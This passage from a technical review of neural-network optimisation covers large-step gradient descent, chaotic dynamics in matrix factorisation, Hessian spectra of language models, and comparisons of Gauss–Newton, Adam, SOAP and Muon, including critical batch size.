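These results matter most for very small ε, since the constants can be enormous. For ten examples with a margin of 0.1, the constant in Gong and Li's bound is about 370 million. Their exponent can also be far from the best. It is 15 for three-dimensional data with that margin, whereas the exponent of Wen and colleagues is 1. However, Gong and Li's exponent stops growing once the dimension is well above 1/γ², while the exponent in the table keeps increasing with the dimension and the number of examples. Gradient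 descent does better still when the step size grows as the loss falls. Gong and Li cite a proof that it then reaches an arbitrarily small loss after about 1/γ² steps, which no method that uses only gradients can improve on in general.

In November, *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* bounded the weights themselves, for data with certain symmetries. Large steps can leave a sideways component in the weights that lasts a long time and keeps the dividing plane from reaching the largest margin, even after the loss is small.

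The advantage of large steps extends beyond exact gradients and linear models. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* that stochastic gradient descent also converges on separable data with any fixed step size. The noise can push the weights out of the stable region again, but they return within a bounded number of steps, and exits become rarer as the loss falls.

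Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied three points on a line, with the middle point labeled differently from the outer two. No single threshold can separate them, but two ReLU neurons can. From a range of starting points, a large step causes one spike in the loss, and two to five steps later the loss is exponentially small. A step can also land in a region where both neurons output zero on all three points, and training then stops permanently with a loss of at least 1.9.

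Small changes to the problem can remove the benefit. If the classes overlap, gradient descent with large steps can cycle forever. In adversarial training, which fits each input after the small change that most increases its loss, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that small weights can keep flipping sign and keep the loss high for the whole run.

### Factoring a number: the exact limit and chaos next to it

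The loss ½(ab − y)² also allows an exact answer. For y = 1, it is the two-parameter example from the first section, whose minima lie on the curve ab = 1. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which is never below 2, so no minimum is stable if η is above 1. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the largest step size that works from a given start. With s = a² + b², it is the smaller of

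1/|y| and 8/(s + √(s² − 16y(ab − y))).

For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a minimum if η is below the critical step size and does not converge to any minimum if η is above it. For the starting point (1, ½), the critical step size is 1, seven times the step size of 1/7 in the first section.

On the loss ½(xy − 1)², the largest step size at which gradient descent converges from (3, 0) is 0.424, while the curvature at that point suggests a limit of 0.22. With η = 0.4, the loss rises from 0.5 to 9.5 in two steps, then drops below 0.0001 by the ninth. The run ends near (−0.93, −1.07), on the other branch of the curve xy = 1, where the sharpness is 2.02. Very small steps from the same start lead to (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2. That minimum is unstable at η = 0.4 because its sharpness exceeds 2/η = 5.

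Close to the critical step size, small changes in the starting point can change the result completely. These runs all start with b = 0 and use η = 0.4.

| Starting value of a | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.02 |
| 3.05 | 3.31 |
| 3.08 | 2.07 |
| 3.09 | 2.24 |
| 3.10 | none, the run diverges |

Liang and Montúfar proved that this sensitivity persists at every scale. Around any point on the boundary between starts that converge and starts that diverge, even the smallest circle contains some starts that lead to a minimum arbitrarily far out along the curve and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. If the start is chosen at random within the circle, every achievable final sharpness below 2/η remains possible, so knowing the start more precisely does not help predict where training will end.

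This happens because one step folds the plane over itself, so several different points land in the same place. Repeated folding mixes nearby starting points. The topological entropy, a standard measure of this mixing, is at least ln 3, which means roughly that the number of distinguishable paths at least triples with each step.

For the plain loss, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is smooth. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights makes it a fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249. Liang and Montúfar's proofs cover matrix factorisation from special starting points, and they also saw chaotic outcomes in experiments with deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

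This loss also shows that instability alone does not explain the edge of stability, since gradient descent on it can end at any sharpness below 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation often ends well below this limit, whereas neural networks end just below it. They reproduced the networks' behaviour with a simple function of a different form.

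### Step counts when the curvature depends on the step size

The classical method is to find L, a bound on the curvature of the loss surface, then set the step size η to 1/L and calculate the number of steps. For a neural network, L depends on the step size. When the same small network was trained with η = 2/200, the sharpness reached about 200, and with η = 2/300 it reached about 300. No curvature bound holds for all weights of such a network, so L can only be a bound along the training path.

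The descent inequality does not guarantee any decrease in the loss when the curvature equals 2/η, so it doesn't help at the edge of stability. The 2LΔ/ε² bound depends on a guaranteed decrease, so it does not apply to such a run. It still applies to a run with very small steps, such as the VGG run, but L is then the highest curvature on the path, which is unknown until the run ends.

The central flow suggests a replacement for the inequality. Along its path, the loss falls at a rate of η times the squared length of the remaining gradient, which is the gradient without the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. A larger step size increases the factor η, but it also confines training to a smaller region and removes more of the gradient. On the small network, the first effect outweighed the second, and the larger step size needed about a quarter as many steps. But the rate depends on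 gradients and curvatures along the path, so it can explain a step count after the run but cannot predict one from the surface alone.

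## Language models and how many steps ill-conditioning costs

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The number of steps in a training run is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA study, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 3 trillion tokens in batches of about 25 million, which takes about 120,000 steps. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but the model learns as much from the same text only if each step makes more progress. Gradient noise limits that progress when batches are small, and curvature limits it when they are large. We can estimate how many steps unequal curvature adds by training the same model with a method that corrects for it and counting the steps saved.

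### The Hessian of a trained network

The Hessian of a model with 70 billion parameters is too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes about as much compute as a few gradients. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) did this ten times in succession for a model of that size, which gives ten representative eigenvalues and the share of directions each one accounts for.

One estimate puts almost all the weight at an eigenvalue of 0.0145. The other nine values range from −82,000 to 21,000 and together represent about 50 of the 70 billion directions. A second estimate, on different text, puts the bulk at 0.000001. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by the bulk value gives a condition number κ of 1.5 million for the first estimate and 21 billion for the second. Granziol's method cannot distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from zero, so a single condition number means little here.

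*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in trained networks the k-th largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is roughly the largest divided by k. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws in language models too. With a 1/k spectrum and a step size of 1 over the largest eigenvalue, gradient descent needs about 2.3 × k steps to cut the error tenfold along the k-th direction, so 100,000 steps are enough to do this along about 43,000 directions. The largest eigenvalue also depends on the step size, as at the edge of stability, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that it rose during the training of a model with 7 billion parameters.

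The large negative eigenvalues are odd in a trained model, since they mean that the loss still curves sharply downward in some directions. The text used to compute them may explain some of them. For a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data are public, Granziol found that they disappeared when computed on a larger sample of that data, but not on Wikipedia text.

Negative curvature can also be weak. On a plateau in the training of another network, *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured a largest curvature of 2.8 and a smallest of −0.005 at a representative point. With a step size of 1/2.8, gradient descent takes about 1,300 steps to increase the displacement along the direction of negative curvature tenfold. Ill-conditioning therefore makes this saddle slow to escape.

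### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Newton's method, which reaches the bottom of a bowl in one step, goes the wrong way along directions of negative curvature. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this. Let J again be the matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs, and let S be the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The Hessian is then

JᵀSJ + (slopes of the loss in the outputs) × (second derivatives of the outputs).

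The Gauss–Newton matrix is the first term, so it leaves out the curvature of the model itself. With the usual losses, which are convex in the outputs, it has no negative eigenvalues. With squared error, S is the identity, and the matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel matrix JJᵀ. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) notes that the second term vanishes at the optimum of a language model whose predicted probabilities match the true ones, because the slopes there average to zero.

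A Gauss–Newton step replaces the model with its tangent and minimises the resulting loss. For ½(ab − 1)² at (1, ½), the tangent model equals the target of 1 at every point on a line. The step goes to the nearest of these points, (1.2, 0.9), where the true product is 1.08. A second step brings the product to 1.001. These two steps reduce the loss from 0.125 to 0.0000009, whereas one gradient step of size 1/7 reduces it only to 0.083. The error left after each step comes from the model's curvature, which the tangent omits.

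### Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

For a single layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the Gauss–Newton matrix has a trillion entries. Practical optimisers use much smaller preconditioners.

*Adam* keeps two running averages for each weight, M of the slope and V of the squared slope, and updates the weights by

W ← W − ηM/√V.

Like RMSprop, Adam moves weights with small and large slopes about equally far. Its preconditioner is a diagonal matrix, so it can correct for weights on different scales but not for narrow valleys that run at an angle to the weight axes. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

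*Shampoo* uses the matrix structure of a layer's weights. From the gradient matrix G, it accumulates GGᵀ into a matrix L, which records how the rows vary together, and GᵀG into a matrix R, which does the same for the columns. Its update direction is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). For the layer above, L and R have 2 million entries in total.

*SOAP* rotates the gradient onto the eigenvectors of L and R, runs Adam along those axes, and rotates the result back. If the valleys line up with these axes, Adam can correct the ill-conditioning by scaling each coordinate separately.

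*Muon* stores only a running average of the gradient. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces the average with UVᵀ, whose singular values all equal 1. It therefore moves equally far along two directions even if one is 100 times as strong in the average, whereas plain gradient descent would move 100 times as far along the stronger one. Khona and colleagues point out that Shampoo without memory gives the same update, since (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ.

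Muon pushes the singular values of its update matrix toward 1 by repeated matrix multiplication. In the simplest version, each round turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999.

### What full Gauss–Newton saves

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, asked how many steps training still takes when the preconditioner is the full Gauss–Newton matrix. They trained transformers of 45 and 150 million parameters on web text. Runs of the same size all started from the same checkpoint, which AdamW had reached after 5 percent of the standard token budget for that size.

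The main comparison is the number of steps the larger model needed to reach a loss of 3.25, with batches so large that more data hardly helped. These batches held 40 million tokens for AdamW and Muon and 240 million for SOAP and Gauss–Newton. The layerwise version of Gauss–Newton in the table ignores curvature between layers and used batches of 120 million tokens.

| Method | Steps to loss 3.25 | Multiple of full Gauss–Newton |
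|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 54 | 1 |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 78 | 1.4 |
| SOAP | 292 | 5.4 |
| Muon | about 860 | 16 |

At these batch sizes, better preconditioning would remove about four fifths of SOAP's steps and more than nine tenths of Muon's. Most of the savings over SOAP would come from better preconditioning within layers, where SOAP is already designed to correct for curvature. The table has no row for plain gradient descent, so it does not show the total number of steps that ill-conditioning adds.

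Each of the 54 steps takes a lot of computation. The Gauss–Newton matrix is too large to invert, so Abreu and colleagues minimised the loss of the tangent model with Muon, using batches of about 131,000 tokens. One outer step on 240 million tokens therefore contains about 1,800 inner steps, and the whole run contains about 100,000, which have to be done in sequence. After each minimisation, a line search tried the full step and four shorter ones and kept the best. Their code ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. They see the method as a target for optimisers that need less computation, though an imperfect one, because signs in the training suggested that the inner steps did not find the exact Gauss–Newton update.

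A variant that kept the exact cross-entropy loss on the tangent model, instead of approximating the loss with a parabola, did about equally well. Step length is therefore more likely limited by the curvature of the model than by the shape of the loss.

The layerwise version's good result is surprising given measurements by Granziol and Juarev (2026) in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They multiplied the Hessian of a 600-million-parameter model by random vectors, with and without the links between layers. Leaving out the links changed the resulting vector by 94 percent of its length on average. On a model they had tuned to write code, the two results pointed in almost unrelated directions.

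Granziol and Juarev used the full Hessian and random directions, while Abreu and colleagues measured the progress of training and used the Gauss–Newton matrix. The line search also reduces the error from treating layers separately. If a and b are separate layers in the example ½(ab − 1)² at (1, ½), correcting the error through a alone gives a = 2, and correcting it through b alone gives b = 1. Making both corrections overshoots to ab = 2, but half of the combined step gives ab = 1.125, which is close to the target of 1. Abreu and colleagues found that the layerwise version needed shorter steps than the full one to stay stable.

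### Critical batch size

Gauss–Newton loses its advantage with smaller batches. When Abreu and colleagues trained with each method on the same 3 billion tokens, SOAP did as well as Gauss–Newton with batches of up to about 4 million tokens.

A single flat direction shows why. Suppose its curvature is 0.01, the steepest curvature of the bowl is 1, and the slope computed from one example has a noise variance of 1. With a step size η and batches of B examples, the noise keeps the loss in the flat direction about η/(4B) above its minimum. If that excess may be at most 0.0001, η can be at most 0.0004B. Plain gradient descent must also keep η at or below 1 to avoid overshooting the minimum in the steepest direction. A perfect preconditioner removes the limit of 1 from the flat direction.

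| Batch size | Largest η that the noise allows | Steps to cut the error tenfold, gradient descent | Steps with preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 250 | 0.1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 230 | 230 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 230 | 22 |

For batch sizes up to 2,500 examples, a batch ten times as large needs a tenth of the steps, and the preconditioner makes no difference. Beyond that size, larger batches don't reduce the number of steps gradient descent takes. This threshold is called the *critical batch size*, and better preconditioning raises it.

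The language models behaved similarly. Larger batches reduced the number of steps AdamW needed to reach a loss of 3.4, but the gains levelled off near 4 million tokens per batch. Muon and SOAP kept improving up to about 12 million, and Gauss–Newton was still improving at 40 million. With 120 million tokens per batch, the budget allowed only 20 steps, after which Gauss–Newton had reached a loss of 3.45 and AdamW was still above 4.4.

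Gradient descent with momentum stops benefiting from larger batches much earlier than Adam does. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) estimate that its critical batch size is close to 1. Given the same number of tokens, its results got steadily worse as batches grew, while Adam's improved up to a point. With very small batches it beat Adam, even on a model of a billion parameters, in a run of 850,000 steps with 16 sequences each. Ill-conditioning did not make that run need more text than Adam, but it makes training slower because small batches cannot make full use of many machines at once.

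### Comparisons at larger scale

The gains from SOAP and Muon in ordinary training are much smaller than a factor of five or sixteen. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) introduces a cheaper version of SOAP, called FOAM, and compares the methods on models of up to 760 million parameters. The results for the largest model are as follows.

| Optimiser | Final validation loss | Time per step, AdamW = 1 | Optimiser memory, AdamW = 1 |
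|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

SOAP has the lowest loss, but its steps take more than twice as long. Earlier benchmarks also show that the ranking depends on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with 11 optimisers. On a model with 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs of up to about 14,400 steps, roughly the standard length, but AdamW was ahead after 48,000 steps. On a model with 583 million parameters, common choices for the final learning rate, the weight decay and an extra loss term reversed their order.

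Estimates for Muon also disagree. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a report that Muon can reach the same loss as AdamW with as little as half the computation, and other work in which such gains disappear when the step size and weight decay are scaled wrongly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted curves to runs of up to 1.2 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

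Later training runs at larger scale do not support that extrapolation. Khona and colleagues compared the methods on models of up to 72 billion parameters. On the largest model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same trillion tokens, using batches twice as large. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and SOAP stayed stable while AdamW got worse, and SOAP did slightly better than Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon.

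The standard SOAP code recomputes the axes only every ten steps or so and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, the loss surface changed too fast for this, and a model of 8 billion parameters diverged. Recomputing the axes at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed the problem.

Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In the 72-billion-parameter model, each token uses 6 of 512 experts, so a batch of 50 million tokens gives each expert an average of about 600,000 tokens. Most of the weights therefore still train on fairly small batches, where noise matters more and preconditioning matters less.

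### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its loss is the average squared error in the equation at a set of points. The experimenter chooses these points freely and can use the same ones at every step, so the gradient has no sampling noise and the full effect of ill-conditioning is visible.

The derivatives in the equation make the conditioning worse. For example, the equation could be −u″ = f on an interval, with the heights of 30 waves sin(kx), k = 1 to 30, as the parameters. Differentiating twice multiplies wave k by k², so the curvature of the loss along its height is proportional to k⁴, and κ is 30⁴ = 810,000.

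Suppose the height of every wave starts with an error of 1. After 100,000 steps of size 1/L, the loss has fallen by a factor of almost five million, but the broadest wave, which shapes the solution most visibly, still has 88 percent of its error, and the next one has 14 percent, so low loss is a poor guide to accuracy here. One Gauss–Newton step solves the problem exactly, apart from rounding, because the equation is linear in the heights. In a real network, the solution depends nonlinearly on the weights, so Gauss–Newton needs several steps, and the network's spectral bias changes which waves converge slowly.

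Practitioners have begun to use better preconditioners for these networks, and Abreu and colleagues cite work that trains them with SOAP. The closest numerical comparison is on a different task, training diffusion models to generate the states of physical systems. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18 percent below AdamW's after 26,600 steps. Their lead was much smaller when measured by run time instead of steps.

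### Why Adam beats plain gradient descent

Ill-conditioning may be what slows plain gradient descent on language models. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attribute the ill-conditioning to rare words. The k-th most common token appears about 1/k times as often as the most common one, so in a vocabulary of 50,000, tokens beyond the thousandth make up about a third of the text, although each is less than a thousandth as frequent as the first.

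Rare tokens contribute little to the average gradient, so gradient descent learns them slowly. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its slope, which largely cancels this effect. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the gap between the two methods in image networks and linear models by making some classes rare. They also proved, for a simple model in the limit of small steps, that gradient descent is slow on rare classes and that descent using only the sign of each slope is not. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies a similar model without assuming small steps.

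An older explanation for Adam's advantage over gradient descent on transformers is that the gradient noise is *heavy-tailed*, which means that a few batches give enormous gradients. Adam's division limits their effect. But Srećković and colleagues cite experiments in which the gap persisted, and even grew, when every step used all the data, which removes the noise. In their own runs, smaller and noisier batches helped gradient descent catch up, which also counts against this explanation.

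In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations for the gap while tuning the step size and momentum of both Adam and SGD.

- **Rare words.** On human DNA, with five symbols of which four are about equally common, gradient descent still ended with a training loss about 11 percent higher than Adam's. On images with many rare classes, a modernised network and clipped gradients removed about 93 percent of the gap that Kunstner and colleagues had found.
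- **Attention.** Replacing the attention layers of a language model with convolutions left a gap of about 10 percent, compared with 8 percent before.
- **Particular layers.** Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69 percent of the gap on text. Using it only for the input embeddings closed 33 percent.
- **Architecture.** On one image dataset, gradient descent beat Adam by 13 percent on an older network. Three design changes, one of them a smoother replacement for ReLU, turned this into a lead of 12 percent for Adam.

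Rare words therefore contribute to the gap but are not necessary for it. The only consistent pattern was that larger batches favoured Adam, and the batch size at which Adam pulled ahead depended on the data and the network.

Zhang and colleagues explain the crossover with a model that compares gradient descent with sign descent on a bowl whose k-th curvature is proportional to 1/k^β. If β is below ⅔, gradient descent has the better guarantee at every batch size. If β is above ⅔, sign descent has the better guarantee once batches are large enough, and sometimes at every size. The measured spectra have β close to 1, which is in the range that favors Adam. However, the guarantees are upper bounds, and the model aligns the bowl's axes with the individual weights, which is the best case for a diagonal preconditioner.
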